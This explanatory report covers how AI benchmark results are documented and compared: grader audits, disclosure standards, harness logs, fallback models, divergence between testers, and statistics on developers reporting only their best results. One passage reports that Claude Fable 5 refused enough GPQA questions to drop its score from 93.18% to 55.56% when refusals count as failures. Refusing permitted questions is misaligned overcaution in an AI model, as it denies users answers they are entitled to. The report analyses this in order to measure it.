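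Chehbouni and colleagues recommend developing the grader on a pilot set that combines a random sample with deliberately difficult cases. Difficult cases help find faults quickly but would distort an estimate of the grader's usual error rate. A tester who uses the pilot labels in an error audit should therefore report the two groups separately and calculate the error rates from the random sample. A fresh sample would be better, because the tester has adjusted the grader to the pilot set.

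### Who has to follow them

These standards are all voluntary, so developers can adopt all, part or none of STREAM. Reuel and colleagues deliberately avoid grades, pass marks and rankings, so the only consequence of an omission on their site is that readers can see it.

Official guidance in the United States is also voluntary. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST AI 800-2, which contains advice for testers but no requirement to publish anything.

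The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Their technical documentation must describe the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The regulator can request this documentation, but developers do not have to publish it. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and developers who sign its safety chapter commit to rigorous and reproducible evaluations.

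The Act does not mention decoding settings, extraction rules or model graders, so a developer could describe its "evaluation strategy" in general terms and leave out the choices that affected the score. Dhar and colleagues call a related problem "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or selectively positive. A detailed voluntary standard such as STREAM could help if regulators used it to judge whether documentation is adequate, since its minimum requirements are much harder to meet with a vague paragraph.

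### Forms or logs

Reuel and colleagues argue against documentation that people fill in by hand. They say it takes effort, repeats work already done for other documents and leaves the information in separate files that are hard to compare, and that developers have seldom adopted such forms. They propose collecting records automatically instead. Every Eval Ever has converters for three widely used harnesses, including lm-evaluation-harness, and stores both overall scores and item-level results.

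A harness can also save this information automatically. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a program for comparing models with a model grader. Each run saves the command that started it, the grader's prompt, the length limits, whether the program swapped the order of the two responses, the software versions and a table of every verdict. Such a log contains the values the program used, which a paper may not contain. CyberMetric's paper, for example, didn't match its script.

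Verma also proposes an automatic check that would reject a run if a required field is empty, if the version of the extraction or scoring program is missing, or if the model's version is a movable label such as "main", which can point to different files over time. With a written form, nothing stops a person from entering "latest version".

But software can log only what passes through it, so a log won't show whether the human graders were qualified, why the tester chose a particular rubric or whether anyone checked the answer key. Chehbouni and colleagues see making people think about such decisions as a main purpose of the questionnaire, which automatic logging would defeat. Automatic collection also can't recover a setting that nobody published, and the same model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, which Reuel and colleagues have to match up. They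 use a language model to write benchmark descriptions by summarising existing documentation, and the descriptions are then checked for factual consistency.

The harness should record the settings and item-level results, and a person should write a page on the graders, the error audit and the reasons for any change made during the evaluation. Reuel and colleagues make a similar division when they leave decisions made before a run to preregistration systems, because published results seldom show those decisions.

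### The same disclosure for every test, or more when the stakes are higher

A test of whether a model could help make a weapon needs a more thorough report than a chatbot's score on school arithmetic. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of automatic summaries, where an error matters more in a hospital than on a book review forum. Their questionnaire therefore begins with the intended use and its risks.

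McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for tests that inform decisions about releasing a model. They tried to limit the work of reporting by asking for information that a rigorous tester would already have, and by letting developers describe shared settings once. Even so, a report on ten benchmarks has to address most of the 28 criteria ten times. Dhar and colleagues would accept a much less detailed record to get one from nearly every developer.

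Reuel and colleagues try to serve both researchers and other readers by keeping one record and displaying it in two ways. Researchers see which fields are missing and how the settings of two results differ. Other readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues also accept partly filled records because they consider some structured information better than none. STREAM instead sets a fixed minimum, which makes it harder for developers to omit a field that would embarrass them.

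It is better to set disclosure requirements by the effort each item takes than to apply one rule to all of them. A harness can save the decoding settings, the extraction code and the grader's prompt with almost no effort, so there is little reason to require them only for important tests. But an error audit of five models can need about 1,400 expert labels. That much work makes sense before a decision about biological risk but not for every minor benchmark, and testers who skip the audit can still say so in one line.

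### Secret questions and hazardous detail

There are two legitimate reasons not to disclose everything about an evaluation. Developers can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and the questions then no longer measure what the model can do. Some biological and chemical questions would also help people who want to cause harm.

STREAM allows testers to withhold hazardous detail only if they give it to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the model report includes a statement from that party. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a sample question. Their example hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but keeps the structure of the task, the approximate length of each deleted passage and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test.

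The value of an outside statement depends on what its author did. An institute that received the files can confirm that they exist, and one that re-marked a sample of the answers can also say something about the score. STREAM asks for a statement relevant to the withheld information but doesn't specify how much checking it requires, so the report should describe what the outside party checked.

Testers who keep their questions secret can publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code. Verma's proposed run record includes hashes of the question list, the prompt template and the model's outputs. If two testers publish the same hash for their question lists, readers know that the lists were identical without seeing them. A tester who publishes the hash before a run also can't replace the questions later without detection. Readers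 can't judge the quality of the questions from the hash.

Most information about grading is neither hazardous nor useful for training. The main exceptions are the rubric and the reference answers. A tester can keep every question secret and still publish the grader's name and version, the decoding settings, the number of unreadable answers and the results of the error audit.

### Fixing the settings instead

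Another approach is to standardize the prompt, decoding settings and extraction rule. Testers can then report the setup's name and version number instead of a long list of fields, as with SacreBLEU in machine translation. Standardizing also gives them fewer chances to pick a setting that makes results look better.

OLMES, a standard that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, fixes the prompt wording, the worked examples and the method for turning probabilities into an answer for a group of multiple-choice benchmarks. Since weak models often do better on full answer texts than on lettered options, OLMES requires evaluators to score each model both ways and keep the higher result. This choice is still made after seeing the scores, but the rule is public and applies equally to every model.

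In EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues ask developers to report every benchmark at least once without worked examples, so that readers have a common basis for comparison, and let them add results from other settings. On their own sample card, however, six of the ten benchmarks have no score of this kind, so readers lack that common basis for most of the card.

A fixed setting can also treat models unequally, as RedSage-Bench's stop sequence and SecEval's five-token limit did. Verma wants testers to repeat his procedure for choosing the generation cap with each model and task, and does not argue for a universal harness. A standard can partly address this problem by specifying such a procedure instead of a value.

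A standard that allowed only one set of test conditions could understate a model's dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues want to measure the most that a model can do, since a determined user would not stop at the standard prompt. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, a longer limit and the best of five attempts. Testing only under standard conditions would miss that 16.4-point difference.

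The disagreement is mostly about what the score is for. Verma distinguishes a controlled comparison, in which all models receive the same prompt, from an operational one, in which each model receives the format it was built for. Fixed settings suit the controlled comparison, while settings adapted to each model suit questions about what users will experience or the best a model could do. Developers can serve both purposes by publishing both scores, clearly labelled.

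Fixed settings reduce the need for disclosure but don't remove it. A report that names a harness also needs to give its version, because EleutherAI's harness gave different MMLU scores before and after a rewrite of the test. Most harnesses also don't fix the inference engine, numerical precision or exact model file. If the standard includes a model grader, somebody still has to measure its errors.

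### A filled-in record

*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the run behind the three GSM8K scores more fully than most papers would, so it is a fair test of what a complete record requires. The table compares its description with the fields that the earlier experiments showed to matter.

| Field | What Verma's text gives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Luv Verma, a third party | Supplied |
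| Model | Qwen3-8B, without the exact revision | Partly supplied |
| Questions | All 1,319 in the GSM8K test set, without the dataset revision | Partly supplied |
| Date of the run | Nothing | Open |
| Prompt and worked examples | Nothing | Open |
| Reasoning mode | Nothing | Open |
| Temperature and sampling rule | Greedy decoding | Supplied |
| Penalties and stop sequences | Nothing | Open |
| Generation cap | 512 tokens | Supplied |
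| Truncation rate | Nothing for this run | Open |
| Attempts per question | One | Supplied |
| Inference engine | vLLM 0.11.0 | Supplied |
| Precision, GPU and batch sizes | Nothing | Open |
| Extraction rule | Three rules in words, without the code | Partly supplied |
| Normalization | Nothing | Open |
| Denominator rule | Not stated, but all three scores are shares of 1,319 | Can be inferred |
| Grader | A program, without the rule for comparing numbers | Partly supplied |
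| Primary extraction rule | None named, but all three scores published | Open |
| Error audit | Observations from reading responses, without error rates | Partly supplied |
| Item-level results | Not published | Open |
| Standard error | Not stated, but 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 points by the usual formula | Can be calculated |

Readers can work out some details for themselves, such as which denominator was used. Dividing each extraction rule's count of correct answers by 1,319 gives exactly the published percentages, so answers in which a rule found nothing must have counted as wrong.

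The same record passes the reproducibility check in Evaluation Cards, which covers the temperature and the generation cap. But an EvalCard could not be fully completed from it, because it doesn't show whether the prompt included worked examples. It would also fall short of STREAM's minimum for describing how the tester got answers from the model, which includes the prompting method. Verma's own checklist includes normalization and the treatment of missing answers, and the description of this run states neither.

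The open fields could explain why this run scored lower than Verma's separate test of generation caps, which used the same engine and decoding method. Taking the number after the four-hash marker gave 1,159 correct answers in this run's stored output, 55 fewer than the 1,214 implied by the other test's strict score. A later sweep gave 91.96%, or 1,213 correct answers, one fewer than that test. An appendix describes strict scoring as taking the number after the marker, which suggests that the extraction rule was the same and that the prompt is the more likely cause. Comparing one complete prompt from each run would show whether that is right.

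## What reports leave out, and how to compare their scores

Most published scores come with less information than Verma's. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* grew out of two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, the researchers still could not tell which score to cite. The two testers had used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, instructions and a stopping rule. The maintainers of the official scaffold had also changed its version label in the meantime, which made its version hard to recover.

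### Three audits of practice

In the largest audit, Reuel and colleagues applied their Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Thirty organisations contributed the results, which came from harness logs, leaderboards and volunteers. The results cover 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lack at least one field in the minimal reproducibility check, 95.6% lack the generation cap and 93.9% lack the temperature. For agent benchmarks, the check also requires the evaluation plan and its limits, which are missing from every combination.

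A blank field shows only that the setting did not reach the database; the original report may still state it. This matters most when comparing developers with third parties. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database holds a result from each. On average, the developers' records have 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, and the third parties' records have 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers disclose less, but part of the gap could come from how results enter the database. A converter can copy the settings from a harness log, while somebody who takes a score from a blog post has to look them up and type them in.

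Their figure for benchmark documentation needs similar care. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the 28 fields in the full schema filled in, but many of those fields come from a source that has matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably has no description in that source, however well its creators documented it.

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) audited 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that chain several steps, such as finding documents and then answering from them. Of these papers, 75% omitted controls on randomness and 61% omitted the intermediate steps. Without those steps, a reader can't tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model. Even if the 55 papers were a random sample, the margin of error on each percentage is 11 to 13 points.

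The audit of twelve papers is the smallest, and it is the easiest to check because it publishes every mark. One person marked each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of up to five fields.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and software environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Decoding and other inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
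| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' lower mean comes from their marks on the benchmark description, cost and failures. The paper partly attributes it to the scaffold field, which only the agent papers have, but they did better on that field than on average, so leaving it out would lower their mean to 0.36. On inference settings the two groups are about equal, and only two of the twelve papers earned full marks.

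A second rater might have changed two or three marks, by the paper's estimate. Changing three of the agent papers' 40 marks by half a point would move their mean by less than 0.04, so using a single rater is a minor problem. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because all twelve are well-known papers that introduced a benchmark. People who report a new model's score on SWE-bench today may disclose more or less than the benchmark's creators did.

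### What current system cards contain

A system card is a document a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains much more about evaluation settings than one would expect from the database figures, though the amount varies by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Grader | Repeats | Other choices that the section discloses |
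|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Automatic thinking, at most 1 million tokens in total, blocked websites |
| DRACO, 100 research tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, with the prompt from the original paper | Five gradings per response | Only the final report counts, without the steps that led to it |
| CritPT-Corrected, 71 physics problems | Claude Opus 4.8, with reference solutions | 16 attempts | Experts corrected 31 of the problem statements |
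| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, 70 tasks | Hidden test programs | 10 or 12 attempts | Claude Code as the scaffold, maximum thinking effort |
| ProgramBench, 200 programming tasks | More than 247,000 automatic tests | Not given | 34 tasks left out, no six-hour time limit |

For Humanity's Last Exam, the section names the grader, Opus 4.6, but not its prompt or error rate. It mentions no extraction rule, so the grader presumably reads the response and finds the answer itself. It also gives no temperature for the tested model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment on the same benchmark, scores from two graders differed by 6.4 points, which suggests how much the missing details could matter. When the tested model could search the web, Anthropic used Claude Opus 5 to look for transcripts in which the tested model had found the answers online, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. The section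 doesn't say how many cases were confirmed, so readers can't calculate the uncorrected score.

The DRACO section is a better example for other reports to follow. The benchmark's creators used Gemini 3 Pro as their main grader, which is no longer available. Anthropic names the replacement, notes that changing the grader can move scores on this benchmark by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking, and warns readers not to compare its scores with the original ones.

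These descriptions sometimes contain mistakes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max" to "high". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. Publishing a list of changes, as Anthropic did, lets readers find such errors.

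OpenAI spreads the information over more documents. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitoring and preparedness for severe risks, while its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents headline capability scores, such as 98% on the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4. Readers therefore can't compare the two companies' capability scores from their system cards alone.

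Charts that compare several developers' models often combine results from different testers. Anthropic's card shows scores for Claude, GPT and Gemini models on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems drawn from recent mathematics papers. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, four times per problem, and took the other scores from the public leaderboard. Without tools, Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.0%. Mythos 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals just over two problems, and Anthropic could not rule out that some of the source papers' abstracts were in Mythos 5.1's training data. Its lead over Gemini equals about 12 problems, so an unnoticed difference in settings is less likely to explain it.

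### Refusals and fallback models

Some recent models refuse many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and the service can pass a refused request to another model. A score reported under the first model's name then includes answers from the second. Vals AI, an independent tester, discloses in *Claude Fable 5* that it let Claude Opus 4.8 handle every request Fable 5 refused. This mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

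*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives the scores under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The 37.6-point difference came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, which were two-fifths of the credited answers. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who checked just the average would have thought the rule unimportant.

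The two scores also give a range for Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. It must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 got that many right in its place, and at most 44.4%, since it got 55.6% right itself. Its accuracy on the rest was therefore between 89% and 100%. The 93.18% matters to someone choosing a service and the 55.56% to someone who needs Fable 5 itself to answer, but neither is a good measure of the model's knowledge.

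A short label can prevent most of the confusion. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", which puts the effort level and the fallback rule next to the score. Evaluators can also leave out the tasks that used a fallback model, but this changes the test. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI also noted that Fable 5.2's score excluded nine such tasks, so the two models' scores do not cover the same tasks.

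### How often scores and rankings diverge

Readers can seldom check one tester's result against another's. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold.

The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporting party. It is probably lower because most of those pairs, roughly 900, have no metric that two parties both reported, so no divergence could be detected. The 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores differ, although it covers only the few results that several organisations chose to publish.

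The threshold ignores sampling error, so the figure isn't an error rate. When Epoch AI repeated GPQA Diamond with the same implementation, scores spanned about six points. On a test that small, chance alone can make two correct results differ by more than the threshold.

Scores agree more closely when testers use the same scaffold. Anthropic's card compares its runs of two older Claude models with the scores on public leaderboards, and both sets of runs used Claude Code as the scaffold.

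| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's own score | Public leaderboard | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% | 2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | 3.3 |

Epoch AI also found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond matched those from independent runs. These cases are some evidence that developers don't routinely inflate their results, though a developer has little reason to publish an unfavorable comparison.

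Even the same tester can get different scores after changing its software. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, to let it control how long newer models think. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with the old version. With the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic published both sets of scores and does not regard the differences as meaningful.

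Berriche and colleagues tested how much rankings depend on the pipeline by rerunning their ten models on all eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a common harness. The harness standardised the nine configuration fields wherever the task allowed and kept the questions and reference answers unchanged. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The typical shift may be smaller, because each model had eight chances to move that far and models with nearly equal scores can swap places easily. Still, someone choosing a security model from a single leaderboard could pick a different one after a change of harness. When Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, the order of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons.

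Berriche and colleagues also compared rankings between benchmarks. One common factor explained 95.25% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, which suggests that most of the tasks measure largely the same thing. But for two tasks that appear in nearly the same form in CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, the model rankings differed considerably. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for one task and 0.24 for the other. With ten models, a tau of 0.29 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 29 of the 45 possible pairs. The researchers trace most of the disagreement to scoring rules, since one version of a task gave partial credit where the other did not, and the two treated alternative names for the same thing differently. Ten models are too few to estimate either tau precisely.

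### A procedure for comparing two published scores

Readers usually have two numbers and an incomplete description of each. The following steps show whether they can rank the models anyway.

1. Put the two reports side by side, field by field, from the dataset version to the aggregation rule.
2. Mark every field that either report leaves open. Treat a harness default as known only if the report gives the harness version and states that the tester kept the defaults.
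3. Estimate how far each difference and each open field could move the scores.
4. If both testers published their outputs, mark all of them again with one extraction rule, one grader and one denominator rule.
5. Rank the models only if the gap is clearly larger than the uncertainty that remains.

GPQA Diamond is a good test case because it is simple, with 198 multiple-choice questions. But the four harnesses Epoch AI compared run it differently.

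| Harness | What the prompt asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line with the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss script | The final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line with the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

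Suppose one developer reports 80% for its model and says only that it used the gpt-oss script, while another reports 74% for a different model and says only that it used lm-evaluation-harness. The prompts differ, and so do the temperatures if both developers kept the defaults. Readers can't tell what reasoning effort, generation cap, API provider or number of attempts each developer used, whether either changed the extraction rule, or how each treated refusals and failed requests.

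Scores on the same benchmark may come from different sets of questions, so the set needs checking too. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties. SecBench describes 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released, and Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 multiple-choice questions in English.

Readers can calculate the most that missing questions could change a score. A model that scored 70% on 477 of 500 problems solved about 334 of them. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it had failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it had solved them. The same calculation works for refusals and failed requests if the report gives their number. The report in the example doesn't give it, and the Fable 5 scores show that refusals alone can change a score on this benchmark by more than 37 points.

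No such limit exists for a prompt or a temperature, so readers have to rely on experiments with similar models. When Epoch AI tested different prompts and temperatures, the scores of gpt-oss alone ranged from 74% to 80%, the entire gap between the two reports, although the differences were not statistically significant. A six-point gap can therefore appear without any difference between models. This range is only a guide for other models, whose scores could vary more, because a prompt that suits one model can make another fail.

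The API provider is a larger unknown for open-weight models. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete responses, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-120b needs a limit above 32,000 tokens, which several providers didn't offer. The router forwarding requests to another provider didn't pass on the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

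In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request as wrong if it still failed after three retries. For the results it publishes, it repeats runs with such failures, so the experiment overstates how much they would lower scores in a well-run evaluation. These failures are common with newly released models, which readers most want to compare.

A reader with the stored outputs could settle the extraction and denominator rules, count the empty responses and compare the two models question by question. However, the prompt, temperature and provider would still differ between the two models.

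Even if every field matched, the sampling error would be too large to rank the two models. With one attempt per question, the standard errors are 2.8 points for the score of 80% and 3.1 points for the score of 74%. The standard error of the difference is then 4.2 points, if the two sets of marks are independent. The gap is 6 points, and it would have to exceed about 8 to be statistically significant.

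The procedure is more useful when the gap is large. In Anthropic's card, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% on the public leaderboard. Both used maximum thinking effort but ran in different scaffolds, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for its own scores. The usual formula produces this figure if each of the 660 or 990 attempts counts as a separate question. It is probably too low, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, a model solves each task either every time or never, so the repeats add no information, and the standard error is about 6 points for each model and 8.5 for the difference. Even then, the gap of 18.5 points is just over twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

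The scaffold is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. An effect of that size on Terminal-Bench would account for most of the gap. A reader can conclude that Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI, which is enough for someone choosing between the two products. Epoch AI suggests comparing the models themselves by running both in a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent.

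## Whether disclosure reduces selective reporting

Even when two reports disclose identical methods, comparing them can mislead if one tester tried ten set-ups and published only the best result. Disclosure is supposed to discourage this. Whether it does depends on what testers have to disclose, and most of the evidence comes from other disciplines.

### Signs of selection

Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, which search programs use to find texts with a similar meaning. Many also take a short instruction, or prompt. The MTEB leaderboard shows one score per task, from a single prompt that the developer may choose. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) had language models write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks and tested six small open models with all of them. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median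 of the scores that the same model got across these prompts.

Selection would produce this pattern, but it has other possible causes. A developer who trains a model on one instruction will get better results from that instruction without comparing it with others. Some published scores were also too low, since on three tasks the BGE models did worse with their default prompts than with most alternatives. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that selection need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. If the developer of bge-large did this while the others kept their defaults, the model would rise from fifth to third.

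Selection between whole models is better documented. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where people vote between two models' answers, and then released the best one.

Research papers also include choices made after an evaluation. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, read 28 papers about a new kind of model that returns probabilities for a list of options instead of writing text. All 28 appeared within nine days of the first commercial release. At least seven changed a design, metric or threshold after an evaluation, and three added a comparison model after seeing results. In one paper, a series of redesigns raised the correlation with the reference scores from 0.576 to 0.797. One of the seven had preregistered its analysis.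 Tang and Zheng could count only the changes visible in the text, so the real number may be higher. Changes were also easiest to count in the papers most open about them.

None of this evidence concerns the choice of a grader or proves intent. No published study appears to measure how often testers pick a grader after seeing the scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) comes close, auditing 227 papers that use model graders to compare systems. But an audit of what papers disclose cannot find a grader that the researchers tried and never mentioned.

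Researchers have measured how much the choice of model and prompt could change a study's results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as identifying the political position of a text, with 18 language models and several prompt wordings. A model that assigns such labels does the same job as a grader. The team used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Where there was no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases.

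These percentages show how often researchers could report selectively, but not how often they do. Researchers who picked one reasonable set-up at random would also have reached a wrong result in about 31% of cases with the best models and half with the smallest. A wrong result is therefore poor evidence of selection, and Baumann and colleagues consider deliberate manipulation almost impossible to detect afterwards.

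Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that graders differ in leniency, so testers can also report selectively by choosing among them. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) recommends reporting the graders a tester considered as well as those used, because different graders can support different conclusions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies whether graders prefer models from particular families, acknowledges that its data could help someone choose a panel of graders that favours one family.

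### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Nobody outside a company can count the variants it tested in private, so Yang and Chen calculate how many it could have tested before its published lead stopped being evidence of a real advantage.

Suppose a developer has k variants, none of them truly better than a rival model, and publishes the one with the highest score. Let z be the published lead divided by its standard error, and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the variants' leads over the rival vary independently, the probability that all of them stay below z is Φ(z) multiplied by itself k times. The lead is still significant at the 5% level if

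1 − Φ(z)^k ≤ 0.05

| Published lead, in standard errors | Most hidden tries it can survive |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 8 |
| 3.0 | 37 |

Real variants of a model are far from independent, because they share most of their training and tend to get the same questions right. Ten near-copies give a developer hardly more chances than one. Yang and Chen allow for this by splitting the error in each lead into a part common to all the variants and a part specific to each. With r for the correlation between the leads and g for the common part, the probability that the highest lead exceeds z is:

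1 − the average over g of Φ( (z − √r × g) / √(1 − r) )^k

As the correlation r between variants approaches 1, the number of variants tried stops mattering. Outsiders don't know this correlation, so Yang and Chen plot a "sensitivity curve", which shows the largest number of variants that could have been tried with the result still holding up, given the lowest correlation a reader is willing to assume. In their scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The curve doesn't show how many variants a developer tried.

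It is easy to use the wrong correlation in this calculation. In one family of fine-tuned Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 between marks on individual questions but only 0.46 between the scores that would determine the ranking. The ranking score gives equal weight to MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319. GSM8K is noisier and accounts for 91% of the variance in the combined score, and the variants agree less on it. When Yang and Chen treated each MMLU subject as a single block, the correlation between the scores rose to 0.92, so even the corrected figure depends on how one assumes the questions were sampled.

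They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden tries. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection is therefore a secondary problem for nearly all of these pairs. The ranking may still separate good models from bad ones, since neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to be close.

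Selection matters for the few leads that pass the ordinary test. The top-ranked model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead still passes after adjusting for 11 tries with no assumption about how similar the variants are, or for 13 to 17 tries at typical measured correlations. It would pass at 27 tries only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.849, once uncertainty in the other inputs is included. The figure of 27 is only an illustration because it comes from a different platform, and Yang and Chen do not claim that this developer tested variants in secret. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors passes at 27 tries under all the adjustments they show.

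The calculation only partly applies to graders because it treats errors as sampling noise. Sampling noise shrinks as a test grows, but a grader's leniency towards one model does not. On a long test, a biased grader can therefore produce a lead of many standard errors, which would easily pass the calculation. Hidden graders are easier to investigate than the 27 unreleased models, though, because readers cannot run those models but can run most graders. A reader who has the stored answers can score them with twenty graders and see where the published grader's result falls.

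Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidate models and a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. A declared number is weak evidence on its own. Testing the chosen model again on fresh questions would also work, since any luck that helped it get chosen would not carry over to them.

### Naming the grader used, or every grader tried

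By the earlier calculation, a tester who tries five graders and publishes the highest score gains about 2.5 points. If a rule requires the report to identify its grader, with version and full prompt, the tester can comply fully and still keep those points, and the report will look more trustworthy than before.

Naming the grader may still have some indirect effect on selective reporting. Readers can question an unusual choice, and a developer who changes graders between releases has to reveal the change. Critics can also repeat the grading with another model. But developers can easily defend any widely used grader, and these checks only work if someone does them. Other kinds of disclosure change the incentive to report selectively more directly.

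| What the tester publishes | What the tester can still gain by choosing | How a tester could evade the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The grader used | The full gain | No evasion needed |
| Every grader tried, with its scores | A better headline, which readers can correct | Leave a grader off the list |
| A primary grader named before any grading | Nothing, if the tester keeps to it | Grade in secret first, or register several plans |
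| The stored answers | A better headline, until somebody grades them again | Publish only some of the answers |

A list of every grader tried relies on the team's honesty, and it needs a definition of "tried". Under a workable definition, a combination of model, prompt and settings counts as tried if anyone on the team saw its marks on the benchmark answers before choosing the headline score. This includes prompts that the team tested on twenty answers and dropped. The team can compile most of the list from harness logs.

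Naming a grader in advance removes the advantage of choosing a favorable one only if the tester doesn't already know how the candidate graders behave. A developer who has graded every checkpoint of a model on the same benchmark has learned which graders give it higher scores, so naming one the day before the final run does little. It would be better to keep the grader from the previous release or let an outside party choose.

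### Preregistration for studies that use language models

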